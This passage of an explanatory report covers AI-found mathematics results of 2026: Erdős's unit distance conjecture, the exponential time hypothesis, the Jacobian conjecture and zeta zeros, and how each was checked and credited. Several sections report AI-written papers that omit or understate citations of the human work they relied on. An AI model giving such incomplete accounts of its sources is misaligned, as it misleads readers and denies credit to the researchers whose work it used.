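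An obvious next step is to replace the Gaussian integers with the integers of a richer number field (the rational numbers extended by a root of some polynomial). In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues who examined the proof explain why this looks unpromising. One of them, Will Sawin of Princeton, shows that using more and more primes in any fixed field of the right type exactly reproduces Erdős's bound. Someone who tried a few fields would therefore see no sign that the choice of field matters.

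The model kept the primes fixed and let the field grow. Each number in one of its fields has *f* complex coordinates, where *f* is half the field's degree, so the field's integers form a lattice in a space of *f* complex dimensions. The fields belong to a class in which a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them. The construction takes the lattice points whose coordinates all lie within a fixed bound and keeps one coordinate of each. This gives a set of points in the plane, with a different point for each lattice point.

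In the version by Alon and colleagues, there are constants *A* and *B* for which the set has at most *A*<sup>*f*</sup> points and at least ½*B*<sup>*f*</sup> unit distances, with

*B*/*A* = π*u*/36*v*.

Here *u*<sup>*f*</sup> is a lower bound on the number of unit steps, and *v* measures how sparse the lattice is. If *u* exceeds 36*v*/π, then *B* exceeds *A*, and the number of unit distances grows like the number of points raised to the power log *B*/log *A*. That exponent is above 1 and, unlike Erdős's, does not shrink as the sets get larger.

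The remaining task is to make *u* large while *v* stays bounded. A prime such as 101 can split into 2*f* factors in a field of degree 2*f*, just as 5 splits into two among the Gaussian integers. Each way of combining the factors gives a candidate unit step, so the number of steps grows exponentially with *f*. The lattice must also not thin out too quickly as *f* grows. Work by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich in the 1960s guarantees an infinite sequence of fields that meet both conditions.

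The improvement is small. The explicit example in the companion paper has an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10<sup>−38</sup>. Sawin later raised it to 1.014, which gives roughly one percent more pairs each time the number of points doubles, as The Decoder reported. If *C* were 1, Erdős's exponent would stay above 1.014 until *n* had more than 10<sup>30</sup> digits. But the conjecture concerns behavior as *n* grows without limit, so any fixed gain in the exponent refutes it.

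### How OpenAI posed the problem and checked the answer

OpenAI ran the model on a collection of Erdős problems to test whether it could contribute to research. According to the announcement, it was a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics or directed at this problem, and it had no harness for searching through proof strategies. The website Live in the Future reported that the model received only a machine-written statement of the problem.

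The wording of that statement matters because a request for a counterexample would have been a valuable hint. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, had thought a little about the problem and never considered trying to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI published an abridged version of the model's reasoning, and Arul Shankar, another of the nine, found that a significant majority of it was about constructing a counterexample. The rest was presumably about trying to prove the conjecture, which would make little sense if the prompt had revealed the answer.

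The model generated the mathematics "in one shot", according to Alon and colleagues, and people then used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to improve the exposition. Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney at OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the relevant number theory, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks checking went smoothly because the argument is only a few pages long, and that people might have been less willing to examine a longer one.

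The announcement does not give the number of problems in the collection or the number of wrong proofs the model produced for the others. After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of computation. That helps show whether the success was a fluke, but it cannot replace the missing figures, because OpenAI chose the problem for this test after learning that a model could solve it. Melanie Matchett Wood warns in the companion paper that readers who see only the success can misjudge the state of AI, since models often produce supposed proofs that turn out to be wrong.

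### What the nine mathematicians added

The model's proof used several primes and had to balance their number against the growth of the lattice. Sawin noticed that one prime is enough if it can appear to a high power. Alon and colleagues also replaced the model's sequence of fields, built from extensions of degree 3, with one built from extensions of degree 2, which is slightly easier to write down. They suspect that the model avoided degree 2 because of complications described in its reasoning.

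They also traced the proof's ingredients to earlier work. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument to find numbers with special factorizations. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built sequences of fields with stronger properties than the proof needs. Coding theorists had long used lattices from such sequences, but for problems that were already high-dimensional. The new step was to let the degree of the field grow without limit in a problem about the plane.

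The model's paper did not properly cite this earlier work. Wood notes that if a human author left out such references, mathematicians would assume the author did not know of them, but a model is in some sense familiar with the whole literature. Wang believes that the model's reasoning probably drew on the papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, and asks whether the three had expected an AI company to benefit from their work.

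The nine disagree somewhat about how hard the problem was. Wood believes that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the model's proof, but she adds that without the proof nobody had a reason to assemble them. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of using fields of increasing degree, but he found them too intimidating to pursue. His experience is only slight evidence against Wood's view, because his search was brief and he worked without the rest of the group.

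Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this problem, the list might begin with "look for a counterexample" and "generalize the best known construction". Sawin proposed a third hint, to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded, though he doubted it would reduce the rest to an exercise. Gowers guesses the list is fairly short, and shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated solution of a related problem about distinct distances. He first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because that seemed less likely to require a major new idea.

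The result is significant even though the list of hints is short. Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, and Tsimerman would have accepted it for any journal. These judgments correspond to level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Bloom is more reserved about what the result teaches. He thinks it shows that number theory has more to contribute to discrete geometry than people suspected, but it provides none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed.

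OpenAI described the problem as "solved autonomously by AI", which is fair for the problem-solving stage. But Erdős had posed the question, and Bloom had put it on a list of the ten best Erdős problems a month before the announcement. People at OpenAI selected the collection and recognised that this output was worth sending to experts, and the nine wrote the explanation that most mathematicians will read.

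### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis asserted

The second conjecture concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of clauses can all be made true by setting each variable to true or false. Each clause has three parts, as in "*x* or *y* or not *z*". With *n* variables there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> assignments to try. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that an algorithm from 1985 needs only about 1.618<sup>*n*</sup> steps, but this is still exponential.

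In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that, for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables. This is the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). A stronger version, SETH, is that any saving over exhaustive search approaches zero as the formula's clauses get longer.

OpenAI's algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length *k*. According to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), for a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses it takes

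(*n* + *m*)<sup>*O*(1)</sup> · 2<sup>*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)</sup>

steps. The first factor is a polynomial and matters little. In the second, the exponent still grows with *n*, but it becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of *n*. For any constant *c*, however small, the algorithm therefore takes fewer than 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps on large enough formulas whose number of clauses is not excessive, and a standard reduction deals with the rest. This refutes ETH. It refutes SETH too, because SETH implies ETH. The algorithm even counts the satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

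### What follows and what does not

Researchers had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems have no fast algorithm. For example, if ETH were true, finding *k* mutually connected points in a network of *n* points could not take much less than the roughly *n*<sup>*k*</sup> steps of the obvious method. In a well-known paper, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that no method for comparing two strings of text is substantially faster than the standard quadratic-time one, unless SETH is false. These theorems are still correct, but they no longer give a reason to believe that the problems are hard, and fast algorithms for them may or may not exist.

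P versus NP also remains open. It asks whether every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would prove that the answer is yes, but the new algorithm is far slower than that. It does not necessarily lead to faster algorithms for other problems in NP. Translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT, for example, adds so many variables that it cancels the gain.

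The algorithm will not help anyone solve a formula in practice. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculated that the version that achieves the main bound tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, which no computer could store (Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*). Practical solvers use different methods, and Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat them.

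### Two accounts of human involvement

According to the provenance statement for Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens (roughly ten million words) and "no human input". Anthropic researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and Claude's proof also has a Lean version. Hexagon, the site that hosts the paper, labels the text as primarily AI-generated and the level of human understanding as "some parts", so Anthropic published the proof without claiming that its staff fully understood it.

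OpenAI announced its refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) on 26 October, along with two other results. It called the manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand them (OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). Ryan Williams of MIT led the ETH group and recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Impagliazzo found the first version that OpenAI sent completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before the release. The group planned to write a proof that people could read in full, hold an online review meeting by the end of the year and meet in person in 2027.

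Both proofs belong in class A if the accounts are accurate, because a model supplied the essential argument in each. "No human input" covers only the search for the core algorithm, not the choice of ETH as a target, the decision to publish or the rewriting. The figure of 14 million tokens gives the size of one successful search, but not how many other searches Anthropic ran or how many other problems it tried.

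A Lean check does little to help people understand a proof, as the unreadable first version also shows. Szeider confirmed that OpenAI's formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. Theorists could therefore be confident that the hypothesis was false before they understood why. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote that it was safe to assume ETH was false, though he had not verified the proof himself.

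On the day of the announcement, Shiva Kintali posted a version of OpenAI's proof that is easier to follow because it doesn't establish the best bound. It shows only that for every fixed ε > 0 there is an algorithm whose exponential factor is 2<sup>ε*n*</sup>, which is enough for a refutation. Ryan O'Donnell also gave up the best bound for simplicity in an exposition that Fortnow recommends to anyone who wants to understand the result.

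About a month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, explore constructions and turn sketches into proofs, but attribute the main ideas behind the constructions to themselves. By that account, their proof is probably class H. The same theorem therefore has proofs at opposite ends of the autonomy scale, although Mazor and Pass had the considerable advantage of knowing that ETH was false.

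### What a second lab's result adds

Two models reached the same conclusion at about the same time. Their agreement adds little evidence that the proofs are correct, since both had passed a check in Lean. It does give some protection against a formal statement that doesn't match the original problem, because two separate teams are less likely to make the same mistake when writing one.

Anthropic's model found a similar result in the same month, which is stronger evidence that OpenAI's argument did not depend on a hidden human contribution. If an OpenAI researcher had quietly supplied the key idea, Anthropic's model would have been unlikely to find a similar result so soon. The timing matters because people who hear even a rumour that a rival has refuted a hypothesis know which direction to try. Anthropic gives a date of 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement, which would rule out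 the announcement as a hint. But Anthropic published its paper after OpenAI did, so the earlier date rests on Anthropic's own statement.

Rediscovery also makes luck a less plausible explanation. Suppose two models attempt the same hundred hard problems, each with an independent one percent chance of solving each problem. The chance that both models solve at least one problem in common is only about one percent. An overlap is much more likely if some problems are within reach of current models and others are not. The unit distance problem seems to have been within reach, since most of the ingredients for its solution were already in print. Models from different companies learn from much the same literature, so they could well succeed and fail on the same problems.

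A second overlap came on 23 November, when Anthropic released a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP and VNP are different, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. The conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, is that no polynomial-size algebraic circuit, built from constants, additions and multiplications, can compute the permanent, a polynomial similar to the determinant. Aaronson reported that Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of exp(Ω(log<sup>4/3</sup> *n*)) on the size of such a circuit and OpenAI's gives a slightly weaker bound of exp(Ω(log<sup>5/4</sup> *n*)). The different bounds suggest that neither company simply copied the other's proof. But Anthropic's announcement gave OpenAI a reason to publish any proof it was holding back, or to run its own model on the problem at once, and the release times do not show which it did.

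## The Jacobian counterexample and the zeros of the zeta function: what each result settled

Anthropic announced two mathematical results in the summer of 2026. In July its model Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is therefore false in three or more dimensions but remains open in two. In August an unreleased Claude model proved that at least 67.2% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of 41.6%. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of them do, which the model's method cannot prove. Anthropic published a detailed record of the August run and very little about the July one.

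### What the Jacobian conjecture asserts

A polynomial map takes *n* numbers and returns *n* numbers, each calculated from the inputs by a polynomial. Its Jacobian determinant, calculated from the derivatives of those polynomials, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map sends nearby points to different places, so it can be undone locally. But it might still send two distant points to the same place, and then it can't be undone everywhere. For example, the derivative of the exponential function over the complex numbers is never zero, but the function sends both 0 and 2π*i* to 1.

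The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. In one dimension this is easy to prove, because a polynomial with a nonzero constant derivative is a straight line.

On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample on the social network X. It sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the three numbers

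*f*₁ = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),

*f*₂ = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),

*f*₃ = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Alpöge credited Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

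### Checking an explicit formula

A reader can check the collision by hand. At the second point *xy* = −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2. This gives *f*₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, *f*₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 and *f*₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Checking the determinant takes longer because it combines nine derivatives, but the algebra is routine, and every term containing a variable cancels. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* does the verification in a few lines of Mathematica. Checking the unit distance proof, by contrast, required reviewers who knew algebraic number theory.

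The formal check took no more than a day. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, to verify the determinant and the three-way collision and to deduce that the map has no polynomial inverse. Other people posted Lean versions on the same day. There is little risk that the formal statement differs from the intended one, because the formal definition of the map is less than a page long and anyone can compare it with the posted formula.

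Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* quotes a forum user who wrote in 2017 that, for all anyone knew, "some smart undergraduate can simply write a formula" that disproves the conjecture. But few formulas would work. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) calculates that for three polynomials of degree seven, the determinant could have 1,329 non-constant coefficients, all of which must vanish. The three polynomials together have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each, so a brute-force search was unlikely to succeed.

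### Tao's explanation

*Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) reports that Andy Jiang posted a geometric explanation, also found using AI, a day after the announcement. Tao's post of 21 July explains the example with little algebraic geometry. It starts by multiplying a linear polynomial *L* = *as* + *bt* by a quadratic *Q* = *cs*² + *dst* + *et*², where *s* and *t* are the variables.

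The product is a cubic, which typically has three linear factors. Any of them could have been *L*, so three essentially different pairs (*L*, *Q*) have the same product. Multiplication therefore merges distant pairs, but not nearby ones as long as *L* and *Q* have no root in common. A small change to the pair moves the roots only slightly, so one can still tell which root of the product came from *L*.

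Multiplying *L* by a constant and dividing *Q* by the same constant leaves the product unchanged, so nearby pairs could still have the same product. Tao prevents this by requiring the resultant of *L* and *Q* to equal 1. The resultant is an expression in their coefficients that is zero exactly when *L* and *Q* share a root. The allowed pairs then form a four-dimensional space, but not the ordinary flat space the conjecture is about. Tao therefore keeps only the pairs whose product has an *s*²*t* coefficient of 1. These form a three-dimensional space that a polynomial change of variables turns into ordinary space. In the new coordinates, multiplication becomes Alpöge's map, apart from trivial rescalings and reorderings.

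The collision now has a simple meaning. The output (−1/4, 0, 0) stands for the cubic

*s*²*t* − *t*³/4 = *t*(*s* − *t*/2)(*s* + *t*/2),

and the three points that map to it correspond to the three choices of linear factor.

Tao confirmed by calculation that the restricted space is ordinary, but he had no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it. He disclosed that he had used a chatbot to discuss the problem and check some of the algebra. In August, *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* gave a general criterion that explains the example without coordinates. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), from September, derives essentially the same map from the guess that one component should be *x* + *x*²*y* + *x*³*z*. This route is easier to see once a counterexample is known to exist.

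### The case that is still open

The counterexample also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension. Adding a fourth variable and leaving it unchanged gives a counterexample in four dimensions, because the determinant is still −2 and the three points still map to the same point. This method only adds dimensions, so it gives no information about the two-dimensional case. A counterexample in two dimensions would have been a stronger result, because it would have settled every case.

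AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture as it is now usually stated, as a claim about all dimensions, but did not settle the two-dimensional case. In November Liu wrote that experts mostly care about that case, which "remains wide open".

Mathematicians had shown that several other conjectures were equivalent to the general Jacobian conjecture, so these are now known to be false too. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (de Bondt, 2026) converts the map into counterexamples to one of them, a statement about repeatedly differentiating powers of a polynomial. It also constructs a Jacobian counterexample of an especially restricted form in 90 dimensions. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) gives maps that send arbitrarily many points to a typical output. Gao says that the main idea was his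 and that Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs and the writing.

### Two thirds of the zeta zeros

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a function of a complex variable, describe how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all of the zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on the critical line, where the real part is 1/2. Atle Selberg proved in 1942 that a positive share of them do, Norman Levinson raised the proven share to a third in 1974, and the record since 2020 had been 5/12, the 41.6% in Anthropic's announcement.

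The new theorem is slightly stronger than the headline. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) proves that at least 67.25% of the zeros are both on the critical line and simple, meaning that the function vanishes there only to first order. The percentage is a limit for the zeros with heights between *T* and 2*T* as *T* grows.

Suppose there are *N* zeros in that range. A formula of André Weil's makes it possible to calculate one matrix, with about *N* rows and columns, either from the zeros or from the primes. The calculation from the primes shows that its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space along its axes) add up to about *N*, and their squares to about 4*N*/3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, at least about

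*N*² / (4*N*/3) = 3*N*/4

of the eigenvalues must then be positive.

The zeros limit how many can be positive. Each zero on the line accounts for at most one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair also accounts for at most one. If there are *p* such pairs, at most *N* − 2*p* zeros are on the line, so at most *N* − *p* eigenvalues are positive. Hence *p* is at most about *N*/4, and at least half of the zeros are on the line. A sharper inequality for the same matrix shows that the number of simple zeros on the line is at least about

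4*N* − 2*N* − 4*N*/3 = 2*N*/3.

Changing the weights in the matrix lowers 4/3 to 1.3275, which gives 67.25%.

Much of this was already in the literature. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery assumed the Riemann hypothesis and deduced that two thirds of the zeros are simple. Aryan, and then Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, showed that the calculation from the primes does not need that assumption. Enrico Bombieri noticed in 2000 that negative eigenvalues count the pairs off the line. Goldston and Suriajaya had identified the remaining obstacle and asked what would follow from removing it. Claude removed it by combining these lines of work. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide".

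### How the run went

This theorem was an unrequested result of an attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are other instances of the model with their own tasks.

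| Role | Subagents |
|---|---|
| Developed the key mathematical ideas | 2 |
| Contributed ideas to those two | 13 |
| Tried to develop new ideas and failed | 30 |
| Checked the arguments | 13 |
| Helped write the first paper | 2 |

The whole effort took two sessions and 31 million output tokens, more than twice as many as Anthropic reported for its 3-SAT algorithm. Anthropic says Sumner's part was mostly sending messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

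A transcript of one successful subagent in Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) shows that on the evening of 3 August Sumner typed "c and then let's come up with more ideas and directions", where "c" was an option Claude had offered. Claude started work on that option, proposed seven further directions and launched four of them, writing the instructions for each subagent itself.

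One of these subagents was supposed to bound the number of zeros off the line by counting negative eigenvalues. After fifty minutes it concluded that this count was zero in every range it could compute, so there was "nothing to fit". An hour and a half later it wrote out an argument that counts positive eigenvalues instead, which gives one half. It listed possible reasons to doubt the result, starting with "Too strong to be new", and the Claude instance that had launched it replied, "my prior is that it's wrong". Another run the next morning improved one half to two thirds. The transcript is a good record of the instructions and results, but it only partly shows how the idea arose, because it omits the model's private reasoning and Claude wrote the explanatory notes afterwards.

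Claude then had subagents search for counterexamples, download 54 papers to see whether the result was already known, and re-prove it from scratch. It also recommended that a human number theorist check the work. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another mathematician at Anthropic, studied the argument, derived it independently and wrote a shorter version for experts. Eric Easley, also at Anthropic, worked with Claude on a Lean formalization that passes Comparator. Outside the company, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston examined the paper at short notice. Conrey had once held the record, and Goldston had co-written some of the work that the proof extends.

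The literature check left some questions of credit open. Anthropic's original post mentioned the work of Baluyot and her colleagues but not Aryan's. Anthropic added Aryan's name when it revised the post on 13 August, and it also posted a version of the paper with more historical context that day. The paper lists Claude as its only author, while Alpöge and Furman "take responsibility for its communication". Google DeepMind's team had made the opposite choice for the eigenweights paper.

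### Why 100% would not have been enough

Infinitely many zeros could lie off the critical line even if the share on it were 100%, and a single one would make the Riemann hypothesis false. In an infinite collection, a share of 100% doesn't have to mean every member. Perfect squares, for example, become rarer among the whole numbers as one counts higher, and their share tends to zero. In this sense non-squares make up 100% of the whole numbers, although there are infinitely many squares.

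Claude's paper also puts the limit of this type of argument at about 68.2%, unless somebody obtains new information about how the zeros are spaced. It points out that the same inputs hold for some relatives of the zeta function that are known to have zeros off the line, so those inputs alone cannot imply the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the technique to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, and Maynard saw "no pathway" to it from such approaches.

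In November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that superseded this bound. The proof puts every zero on the critical line, and an older theorem that assumed the hypothesis then implies that at least 67.92% of the zeros are simple. The August bound is now of interest mainly for its method.

### Encouragement and expert direction

Sumner's messages contained no number theory, so the argument belongs in class A on Feng and colleagues' scale. Claude also did part of the discovery stage, because it chose which related question to pursue after failing at the one it was given. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that this was further evidence that AI can do interesting research rather than only solve problems "fed into it". But Claude did not have to invent the goal of raising the proven share of zeros on the line, which was already well known.

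Encouragement is still an input, because it determines how much computation the model spends and when it stops. Without it, Claude would have stopped after 650 failures. Anthropic thinks the messages also helped the model overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress. This is plausible, since Barreto and Price got more from GPT-5.2 by making Erdős problems seem easier. But Anthropic reports no comparison run in which Claude received only neutral instructions to continue, so the effect of "believe in yourself" is unknown.

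Expert direction narrows the search. After the July announcement, the forum post *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation* offered a prompt for getting Claude Fable to find the counterexample again. It recommends working in three dimensions instead of two, looking for a map that sends three points to one instead of two, and avoiding the standard reductions, which turn simple examples into complicated ones. These are hints in Gowers's sense, written by someone who knew the answer, so a model that succeeds with them has completed a construction that a person outlined.

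Expert direction and simple encouragement therefore need to be reported differently. When experts direct a model, they should publish their hints word for word and say which ones they based on a known or suspected answer. If the model fails without a hint, the result is a collaboration. When people only encourage the model, it helps to know how many times they restarted it, how much computation it used, which of its suggestions they chose, if any, and who decided to stop. Anthropic reported most of this for the zeta result, but it did not say how many other famous problems its staff had tried in the same way.

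On the Jacobian counterexample, Anthropic's post adds only a footnote stating that the prompt included similar encouragement. In j2kun's forum thread, one commenter complained that Alpöge and Mathew had not shared the conversation, noted that both are mathematicians, and wondered whether the prompt had included a related 1999 construction by the Russian mathematician Vitushkin. This is speculation. The July counterexample is correct either way, but without the prompt, outsiders cannot tell whether it belongs in class A or class C.

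## OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 and the dispute over uncited ideas

On 1 August 2026, thirteen days after Alpöge posted the Jacobian counterexample, OpenAI announced ten results on open problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, produced them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reported that Bloom considered them more significant than the unit distance counterexample. Within days, mathematicians complained that two of the ten relied on recent human work without proper credit, an objection about originality, which a check in Lean does not test.

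### What OpenAI released

OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript, a Lean proof of each result, and model-written narratives of how the arguments were developed. The table draws on OpenAI's list and on noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

| Field | Result |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | A lower ceiling on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space |
| Coding theory | Lower ceilings on the size of error-correcting codes |
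| Group theory | The first non-sofic group |
| Operator algebras | Connes's rigidity conjecture is false |
| Circuit complexity | Formulas for the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* matrix need at least about *n*⁴/log *n* inputs |
| Quantum games | The chance of winning many copies of a two-player game at once falls exponentially |
| Lattices | Finding the closest lattice point is hard even approximately |
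| Convex geometry | Ehrhart's conjecture on the largest volume of certain convex bodies is true |
| Ramsey theory | Erdős problem 183 |
| Extremal graph theory | Erdős problems 146 and 180 |

The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI's wording makes this the total for all ten problems, although *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) treats it as the cost of each. The figure excludes training the model and the work of OpenAI's staff. It apparently also excludes writing the manuscripts and formalizing the proofs, which came later. Formalization can be the larger expense, as it was in the Miyaoka–Mori case.

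The figure also excludes the problems that Astra failed to solve. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as writing that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not spent much on any of them. OpenAI did not say how many there were. If it tried a hundred problems in total at $200 each, each solution would have cost $2,000. That is still cheap, but the success rate would be 10%.

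OpenAI says that its system generated the mathematical arguments, that people prepared the manuscripts with the same model, and that the model then wrote the Lean proofs. Staff also selected the problems and decided which results to publish. By this account, all ten arguments belong in class A, but OpenAI did not release the prompts that outsiders would need to check this. According to noze, the Lean files use only the three standard axioms and contain no `sorry` in the main proofs. The files list twelve main statements, so an expert checking whether the Lean statements match the mathematical claims can start with those instead of 249 pages.

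### A group that permutations cannot imitate

A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate every finite part of its multiplication table arbitrarily closely. More exactly, for any finite list of elements and any ε > 0, there must be a finite set and a permutation σ(*g*) of that set for each element *g*. For elements on the list, σ(*gh*) must agree with σ(*g*)σ(*h*) on all but a fraction ε of the points, and σ(*g*) must move all but a fraction ε of them unless *g* is the identity. The integers under addition are sofic because each integer *n* can be represented by rotating a large ring of points by *n* places.

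Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and Benjamin Weiss then asked whether every countable group is sofic. Nobody found an exception for more than 25 years.

Two earlier theorems about groups with Kazhdan's property (T), a form of rigidity, supplied much of the proof. In 2016 Gábor Kun showed that a finite imitation of such a group splits, after negligible changes, into expanders, which are networks without bottlenecks. In 2019 Kun and Andreas Thom considered a rigid group *K* and a second group *J* whose elements commute with those of *K*. They showed that if a single expander carries a good imitation of both, every finite part of *J*'s multiplication table must occur exactly in some finite group. This fails for Thompson's group *V*, an infinite group that rearranges binary strings. A sofic group containing a suitable *K* and a copy of *V* that commutes with it would therefore lead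 to a contradiction, provided that a single expander carried the imitation of both.

Kun's theorem gives many expanders, however, and elements of *J* might move points between them. OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together* describes how the model dealt with this. It chose a larger rigid group generated by a rigid subgroup Γ and elements that compress Γ into a smaller copy of itself. In a finite imitation, a compressing element sends nearly every point to an expander at least about as large as the one it started in. But a permutation only rearranges points, so it can't raise the average of any quantity. The model applied this to a bounded function of expander size and deduced that the sizes hardly change. It could then match the expanders and isolate one that carries *K* and *J* together.

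In *A torsion-free non-sofic group*, Fournier-Facio (2026) considers the general criterion behind this argument the key novelty. He writes that experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved the criterion but might not have thought to state it. On the evening of the announcement, he posted a different construction that keeps the criterion but uses standard techniques in place of the model's choice of groups.

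### Two groups with the same algebra

Every countable group gives rise to a von Neumann algebra, an algebra of operators on an infinite-dimensional space. Very different groups can have the same algebra. In the early 1980s Alain Connes conjectured that the algebra determines the group completely if the group has property (T) and every element *g* except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, meaning elements of the form *hgh*⁻¹.

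The idea behind the counterexample already appears in the numbers 0 to 3, written as two binary digits. Adding with a carry, modulo 4, gives 01 + 01 = 10, and adding each digit separately gives 01 + 01 = 00. The two kinds of addition define different groups on the same four points, but the group algebras are the same.

Astra found an infinite version. It combined an infinite commutative group with a second group that acts on it. The algebra of such a combination depends on a probability space attached to the commutative group and on how the second group moves the points of that space, but not on how the points are added. Astra put two addition rules on the same space, one with a carry and one without, and made both compatible with the action. One of the resulting groups has elements that return to the identity only after four repetitions and the other has none, so the groups differ although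 their algebras agree. Astra had first tried to spread a difference between two finite groups over infinitely many copies, but that destroyed property (T).

*ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) gives another counterexample, which Zhou had written up in a preliminary manuscript by 27 July. It uses the same principle but keeps the commutative group fixed and changes the action on it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex and Danus found most of the construction under Zhou's mathematical guidance, so it probably belongs in class C. OpenAI's manuscript acknowledges Zhou's work. According to Zhou, specialists had come to regard Connes's original conjecture as too broad. A narrower version, about the highly symmetric groups that first motivated the conjecture, remains open.

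### The complaint about earlier work

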